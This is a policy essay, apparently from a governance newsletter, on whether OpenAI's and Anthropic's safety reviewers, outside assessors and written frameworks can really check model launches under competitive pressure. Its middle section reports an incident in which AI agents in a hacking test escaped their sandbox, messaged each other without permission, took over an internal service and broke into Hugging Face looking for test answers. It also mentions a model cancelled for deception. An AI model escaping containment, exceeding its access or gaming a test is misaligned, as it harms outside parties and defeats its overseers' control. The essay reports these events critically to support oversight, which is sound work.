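A weak veto and a very strong one can produce the same number of refusals. Suppose product teams at an invented lab come up with 20 risky launch plans a year, and reviewers would stop each with probability *r*. Assume the teams drop a share *r* of the plans before review, to avoid wasting months on plans that will fail. They submit 20 × (1 − *r*) plans. The reviewers stop 20 × *r* × (1 − *r*), and 20 × (1 − *r*)² go ahead.

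| Chance that reviewers stop a plan | Plans dropped before review | Plans refused | Risky launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.8 | 16.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 18 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

An outsider would count about two refusals a year at both the weakest lab and the strictest one, although the weakest made roughly 80 times as many risky launches. The lab with the most refusals is between them in strictness. Real teams will not drop plans in exactly this proportion, but there will be fewer refusals at both extremes as long as people avoid proposing plans they expect to be refused.

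Reviewers may also reject few releases because few warrant rejection. Most updates to an AI model are probably harmless, and even a strict reviewer would approve them. The SSC gained the power to delay releases in September 2024, and there were two formal delays in the 20 months between then and Kolter's testimony. That record is compatible with a strong committee, a weak one, or a run of models that mostly gave it no cause to object.

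### Disclosure that would settle it

In the example, the strict lab differs from the weak one in how many plans teams dropped or changed before review. Labs could record what a product team first proposed, compare it with what the company released, and publish a rough count of these dropped or changed plans. If early plans for a model included full cyber access for all customers and the final version limited it to testers, the record should show who asked for the change and when. A lab whose reviewers work mainly through advice would then get credit for the changes they prompted.

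Disclosing overrides would be just as useful. OpenAI already documents SAG's recommendations, so it could publish how often the chief executive followed them, how often he launched against them and what happened afterwards. For each delay, it could give the planned release date, the objection, who raised it, the changes made and the final date. It should also include launches that went ahead on schedule, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a delay was unusual.

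The Not For Private Gain coalition asked OpenAI to disclose when and how its Safety and Security Committee had required safeguards or delayed models, and to publish the board decision that defines the committee's authority. It suggested including this information in the annual public report that OpenAI must produce under its agreements with California and Delaware. The coalition's members are critics of OpenAI, but these disclosures would help the company if the committee is as strong as OpenAI claims.

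OpenAI has reasons to keep some of this confidential. A detailed account of an objection could show attackers where a model is weak, and staff might write less frankly if they expected the public to read it. These reasons do not apply to a list of dates and broad categories of risk, particularly if OpenAI publishes it some months after the launch. Kolter cited confidentiality when he declined to discuss refusals in an interview Fortune published in November 2025. Six months later he gave the number in open court, with no obvious harm to the committee's work.

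Companies could also manipulate these figures. A lab might set unrealistically early dates and call the missed ones safety delays, or log trivial refusals to make its reviewers look strict. Both would be harder if the lab had to give its planned dates and launch proposals to an outsider before safety tests began. OpenAI's senior staff already have to be available to the California attorney general's office every quarter, so the office could ask for the planned dates then and compare them with the actual releases.

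## Whether the reviewers know enough and are independent

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, but its members first have to be told about a danger, understand it, and be free to act against the company's wishes. The committee's two formal delays suggest that this sometimes happens. An incident in the summer of 2026 gives more reason for doubt, because OpenAI's staff saw warning signs nearly eight weeks before the company understood what was happening.

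### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. AI agents powered by the models got out of the sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 gives the dates:

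| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for each other and reached the internet, both without permission | An internal team saw both |
| June 27 | Probed OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that stopping it was not required |
| July 4 to 6 | Overloaded a shared internal service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew of |
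| July 7 and 8 | Reached the internet again | Staff had restarted the tests |
| July 11 to 13 | Broke into Hugging Face | No known response |
| July 16 and 17 | None reported | After Hugging Face announced an attack, OpenAI asked whether its own data there was affected |
| July 19 and 20 | Took over part of OpenAI's research systems | Staff followed up a new alert, stopped the tests, connected them with the attack and told Hugging Face |

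The June 27 decision is easier to defend than the decision to restart the tests. Suspicious activity is normal in a hacking test, so on-call staff could reasonably have read the alert as a sign that the test was working. By July 5, responders knew that agents had gained administrator-level control of a service outside their sandbox, but the tests still resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know how significant the agents' messages to each other were. Other staff had seen those messages in May and again in June, so the company already had some of the information the leaders needed.

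OpenAI published two accounts on the same day, and they differ slightly about blame. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says they "could have".

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident.

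Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the SSC heard, or when. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes or whether it took part in the decisions that led up to the attack. If the leaders responding on July 5 did not understand the problem, the committee is unlikely to have understood it better. Although a board committee cannot follow every security alert, and this was a test rather than a launch, the committee needed a full account of the incident to judge the launch of Astra. OpenAI released Astra about six weeks after July 19, and one of the models active that day belonged to the same family.

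The outside investigation did not fill this gap. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to look only at July 7 to 13. Those dates cover the attack but leave out the points at which people could have stopped the test: the sightings in May, the advice of June 27 and the response to the July 5 alert. The two groups wrote 91 pages about how the agents behaved, but the company was left to investigate most of its own staff's decisions.

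On August 10, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked about those decisions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). They asked whether anyone had warned OpenAI beforehand, which rules governed when staff must tell the company's leaders, and whether staff had followed those rules. OpenAI's technical report answers many of their questions about dates, but on the rules it mostly describes what OpenAI plans to change.

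Under one of those changes, responders to the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The new rule would have made pausing the default, but only if the alert counted as severe, which is uncertain because it looked routine at the time. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Neither account lists the SSC among them.

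### A part-time committee

The SSC's members have other work. Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer website Quora, according to Inside Philanthropy's profile of the board, and Zico Kolter, the chair, is a university professor. Paul Christiano, the newest member, remained a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the government's testing center. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The committee therefore gained an expert, but the government lost some of his help with its own testing, which suggests that few people are qualified for either job.

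Part-time directors can oversee a large company if they have staff of their own. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it has hired people to give out grants. OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware oblige the company to provide the nonprofit with reasonable personnel and resources at no cost. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have had the nonprofit's committee in mind. The description is still odd, because that committee can halt the company's releases.

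The committee can also call on the company's own safety staff, who know the models far better than anyone it might hire. But they report to executives who want to launch, and some of the staff wrote the assessments that the committee has to judge. Even two or three technical staff who answered only to Kolter would give the committee more real authority, because they could read the original test results and ask why a warning had not been passed on.

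All eleven directors of OpenAI's nonprofit except Kolter and Christiano also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year under the agreements. If the committee has not changed otherwise since 2025, three of its five members sit on both boards. Both directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

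On safety and security, the company's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests, so in principle a director who sits on both boards has the same duty in each. In that respect, the overlap between the boards is less damaging than it looks. It also helps directors learn about the business. Its main danger comes earlier, when someone has to decide whether a launch raises a safety question at all, because a director who has just been working on growth plans may be slower to see one.

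Personal investments also complicate the question of independence. *OpenAI Report Card* points to trial documents showing that D'Angelo, like Altman and Greg Brockman, held shares in the chip maker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. This gives him a stake in OpenAI's demand for computing power, though that stake is only loosely connected to any particular launch. He is also the only current director who was on the board that fired Altman in 2023, so someone who wanted a compliant reviewer probably wouldn't choose him.

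Christiano's appointment on September 9 met the late-October deadline for a second director who serves only the nonprofit. OpenAI's first annual report on its progress toward its mission was due around the same time, but the company does not appear to have published it by early December. Outsiders had hoped the report would show what the SSC had done and what resources it had.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company still controls the rest of the document, but a similar commentary by Kolter's committee would give its members a regular chance to say if they lack staff or receive information late.

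### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Overseers who lack time and staff depend on employees willing to report problems to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

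The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In their open letter, the researchers said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

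OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A lab has good reasons to control some information, such as details of an unreleased model's weaknesses, which could help an attacker. Even a well-meaning evaluator can send those details insecurely. The case is about security if the three broke a clear rule that OpenAI applies to everyone, but about independence if the rule was vague or OpenAI enforced it only against people who had criticized the company.

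The effect on colleagues may be similar in either case. An employee who sees three safety specialists lose their jobs after contact with an outside evaluator will probably send the next evaluator less, or ask a manager first. Meta's privacy order and the law on Boeing's delegated employees both give some protection to people in comparable positions, but OpenAI's published framework gives none to its safety researchers. No public account connects the dismissals with a particular launch, but they matter here because outside evaluators need insiders to explain which results to ask for.

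### Assessors inside the labs

In September 2026, leaders of several frontier labs promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Until recently, evaluators had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to do the embedded work. The timing still supports the conclusion, because the main model in the incident was never going to be released, so nobody would have tested a release version.

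Anthropic went furthest by giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organizations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for project scope, disputes, discussions with employees and conflicts of interest. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A written protocol for discussions with employees could prevent another dispute like Korbak's if it tells staff what they may share.

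The projects are narrow and short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. The team will look at training, tests and internal use. Transluce has six weeks on site to judge whether OpenAI's own tests would detect behavior such as deception and manipulation (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

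Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Many safety researchers think OpenAI's program falls far short of this, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet the pledge, but praised the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. Employee-level access would let assessors follow up on anything unexpected they noticed, such as a strange message, instead of only answering the question agreed at the start.

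Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly what conditions it worked under and what it could not examine, which partly makes up for a limited scope. With the same right, METR and Redwood could tell readers that OpenAI had chosen the seven days they studied, so nobody would mistake their work for a review of the whole incident.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's earlier work at Anthropic apparently helped get a safety document corrected, because METR had access to unpublished material even though it had no formal power. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk through automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic showed METR a draft of its own internal review and five passages missing from the public report, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) then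 published two versions of its review, the second taking account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

METR was harsher on October 20, in a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk from misaligned models was low as of July. Its best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

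This review is good evidence that METR will criticize a company that gives it unusual access. But it appeared only five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, so we can't learn much from it about what that team can find. The conclusion is also worrying for future launches. If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough, the argument weakens with each more capable model, and Anthropic would need better safeguards to reach the same conclusion again.

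### What assessors can change without a veto

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have given any assessor the right to delay or refuse a launch. The comparison with bank examiners therefore holds only in part, because an examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. METR can only publish its findings and hope that someone with authority acts on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on a lab's decisions.

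Assessors can still make another body's veto more useful. Suppose warnings about serious problems must pass from on-call staff to their managers, then to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and then to the SSC, and that 70% get through at each step. The SSC would hear of only 34%. If an assessor independently found half of all serious problems and told the SSC directly, it would hear of 67%, without any change in its formal powers. The gain would be smaller if the assessor relied on the same managers for information, because both routes would tend to miss the same problems.

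Publication can also make it riskier to override reviewers. A chief executive who launches against private advice may never have to explain the decision, but customers, courts and attorneys general can read an assessor's published report. However, the labs choose their assessors and decide whether to invite them back. An organization near the end of a six-week pilot therefore has some reason to avoid embarrassing the lab, even if it never deliberately softens a finding.

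Timing may limit assessors more than anything else. Apollo's four months are longer than the gap between some major releases, and OpenAI can ask to delay publication further, so a report could describe a model that customers have been using for weeks. If assessors could take urgent findings straight to the SSC, they would not have to wait for publication, and the committee could halt the release while it checked the findings.

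## Whether the rules last under competition

Boards, advisers and outside assessors judge a launch largely by rules that the lab wrote and can rewrite. OpenAI's chief executive can change the Preparedness Framework after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), though the board can reverse him. Anthropic's board can change the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the company's trust. Both companies have revised their rules to make allowances for competition.

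### OpenAI's rule about less careful rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped its rule against releasing a model that still scored above medium risk with safeguards in place. It now asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI had a good reason for part of this change. It had measured the remaining risk by repeating its tests of dangerous abilities with the safeguards switched on, an approach it now called "flawed". A model that refuses to help a tester may still help an attacker who words the request differently. But outsiders can check a score more easily than a judgment that safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the new version, approved of the kinds of safeguard the framework listed against misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

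Under the 2025 version, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements for a type of risk if it has "rigorously" confirmed that a rival released a model with High or Critical abilities in that area without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, with information to back up that claim.

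Suppose attackers get past a careless rival's safeguards 20% of the time and past OpenAI's 1% of the time. If the two attempts are independent, someone who tries both models succeeds 20.8% of the time. If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards until attackers get past them 10% of the time, its failure rate is still half the rival's, but the attacker's overall chance rises to 28%. If every attack that works on OpenAI's model also works on the rival's, the overall chance stays at 20%. The relaxed safeguards meet the third condition in both cases, but whether they meet the first depends on how much the two models' weaknesses overlap, which is hard to measure.

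OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and it does not appear to have announced any such adjustment. But whenever SAG assesses safeguards, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, so a careless competitor can make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without a formal adjustment or an announcement. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must both approve a risk report that depends heavily on this kind of argument, while OpenAI's framework has no similar step.

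### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to stop training a model whose abilities outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. According to the new policy, quoted by Axios, if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

There is a serious argument against pausing alone. If the most careful lab stops for six months, a less careful one will probably have the most capable model by the end, and the careful lab will have weaker models for studying the dangers. The argument assumes that rivals would keep going and that their safeguards would be worse. If every lab assumes this about the others, none will pause, even if all of them would prefer a general pause to a race.

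A promise to pause if the other leading labs also paused would avoid most of this problem. Anthropic instead kept a commitment to delay in narrow circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor. A delay does the company the least harm in that situation. The commitment does not apply in a close race, when executives are under the most pressure to launch.

Six months later, in August 2026, OpenAI, which still had a written rule about halting, was the first to slow down when it announced pauses. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. The written rule may have made a difference, but OpenAI's models had also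 just broken into another company's systems, which was reason enough to slow down. Amodei later delayed training at Anthropic, although no rule required it.

### "Halt further development": the Astra case

OpenAI's framework reserves the Critical level for abilities that could cause severe harm in a new way. The 2025 version had detailed examples of safeguards for High models but no standard for Critical ones, so it required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company had specified safeguards that would meet such a standard. OpenAI also wrote that it had no models at this level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

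On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day, and later posts described which work had stopped:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI paused | What it continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in at Hugging Face | Some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's; research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | Smaller-scale training, after the two weeks, under stricter controls |
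| August 7 | Work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Work on Astra that met them |
| August 18 | Its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads | Smaller training runs and tests, including some of Astra's |
| August 28 | Some small experimental runs | The large training run, meant for future versions of Astra |
| September 1 | The same small runs | Preparations for Astra's release |

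On August 18, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But it still applied the April 2025 version when it rated Astra Critical on September 1, and it does not appear to have published the new one since.

On a strict reading, OpenAI broke its rule. Halting development of a model means stopping all development, and OpenAI kept training and testing Astra on a smaller scale. The two-week pause is weak evidence of compliance because OpenAI attributed it to the Hugging Face incident, not to Astra's rating.

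OpenAI reads the rule more loosely. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment", and that the company paused workloads until they complied. The rule's wording partly supports this reading, because the required halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and the entry for cybersecurity refers to specifying "standards". OpenAI announced stricter security requirements on August 7, along with its first warning about Astra. If those requirements counted as the missing standard, the required halt ended as soon as it began.

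By August 18, OpenAI had described several protections in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had isolated risky workloads from the internet and from each other, and it monitored Astra whenever the model used tools. These protections are substantial, but they probably did not count as a standard, which would also have to specify how well they must work. Without a published standard, outsiders had to take OpenAI's word on September 1 that Astra's safeguards were good enough.

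Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing means a lab gives itself "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards and does not require a fixed delay. In her view, OpenAI did not need to stop everything, but someone still has to set those standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last and how strong they are would depend partly on market pressure.

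Competitive pressure may be strongest after a pause ends. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. A lab can recover from a two-week pause, but it pays for monitoring every day, and a rival that doesn't monitor can spend that money on a better model.

### Rules written in ignorance

The best defense of rewriting safety rules is that companies write them before they can know what the rules will need to cover. OpenAI wrote its first framework in 2023, when no model could do what Astra can. A complete halt might even have been harmful, because OpenAI needed to run Astra to find out how it behaved and train it further so that it would refuse more attacks. A sensible rule would have stopped large training runs while allowing safety work, which is close to what OpenAI did.

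Experience can also lead a lab to improve its rules by tightening them. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every research run in which a model used tools, because it thought the main danger was elsewhere. After the break-in, it required monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools in training or testing.

Ignorance is a less convincing excuse for the timing of the Astra decision, because OpenAI had foreseen the problem in April 2025 and had almost 16 months to write the standard. It had also promised to review the framework at least once a year. Instead, it interpreted the rule while a nearly finished model was waiting. Anthropic had similarly narrowed a security requirement about a week before launching Claude Opus 4. Either company may have reached the right answer, but people who badly want to launch are likely to find a loose reading persuasive.

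Labs could keep the benefit of learning and reduce this danger by letting stricter rules take effect immediately and looser ones only after a delay of, say, six months. If a lab releases a major model every four months, the model that prompted the change would usually have to meet the old rule. The delay would need an exception for rules that turn out to be dangerous, and someone not involved in the launch decision should approve it.

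### The framework that California can enforce

How long OpenAI's promises last depends partly on which of its two frameworks contains them. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. But it has named the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as the one it must follow under California's SB 53.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
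|---|---|---|
| Harm it aims to prevent | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation, and other ways of losing control of a model |
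| When it applies | Before deployment, and during development for Critical models | Mainly to models deployed outside the company, with some internal uses |
| Rule for the most dangerous cyber abilities | Halt development until safeguards are specified | No deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable; no rule to halt development |

The enforceable document is therefore narrower where it would have mattered for Astra, but broader in other respects. Its top level for cyberattacks describes almost exactly the same abilities as the Critical level but omits the instruction to halt. OpenAI writes that a model "may be approved for continued development" when the remaining risk is acceptable. A lawyer could argue that this permission implies development must otherwise stop, but an implied rule is much weaker than an explicit one.

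A complaint about the halt would therefore be harder to bring than the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which Nolan covered in February. California would first have to show that the law requires OpenAI to keep a promise made in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's statement that the two documents "together" describe its practices might help, as might the law's requirement of honesty. Enforcement would also depend on somebody noticing a breach, and outsiders know which Astra runs stopped from OpenAI's own account. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

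The law has also had the opposite effect, bringing back a risk related to one that OpenAI had dropped. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, arguing that it needed society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". The 2026 document, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy Californian and European rules, covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and prefers to watch for abuse after launch, so reviewers do not yet have a threshold at which to object.

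### Changes that need someone else's consent

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models. Cancelling it was a bigger sacrifice than a short delay, and it is unclear whether Jain, Altman or a committee made the decision. Jasper Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide. The leaders who cancelled this model could release the next one even if it has similar test results, unless a rule they can't change prevents them.

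Few of the labs' rules are of that kind. OpenAI can change either framework without permission from anyone outside the company and its nonprofit. Its legal department oversees revisions of the Frontier Governance Framework, and the Safety and Security Committee sees material revisions "for oversight", which may not include the right to reject them. OpenAI then has 30 days to publish a change and its reasons, so it could launch a model under the new rule before the public can read it. The committee's power to halt a release is better protected, but OpenAI only has to notify California's attorney general if it changes that power. Anthropic's trustees cannot veto changes to its policy.

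By contrast, a federal order requires Meta's privacy reviews, and a state court order, subject to appeal, requires its protections for teenagers in New Mexico. Meta cannot drop or weaken them by revising a company policy, and a competitor's new product does not entitle it to do so.

OpenAI has argued that AI which speeds up AI development demands "more than voluntary commitments", and has asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Under its proposal, the lab would still decide whether to launch. Such a law could stop a lab from quietly dropping the tests that inform that decision, but the people who face the competition would still make it.
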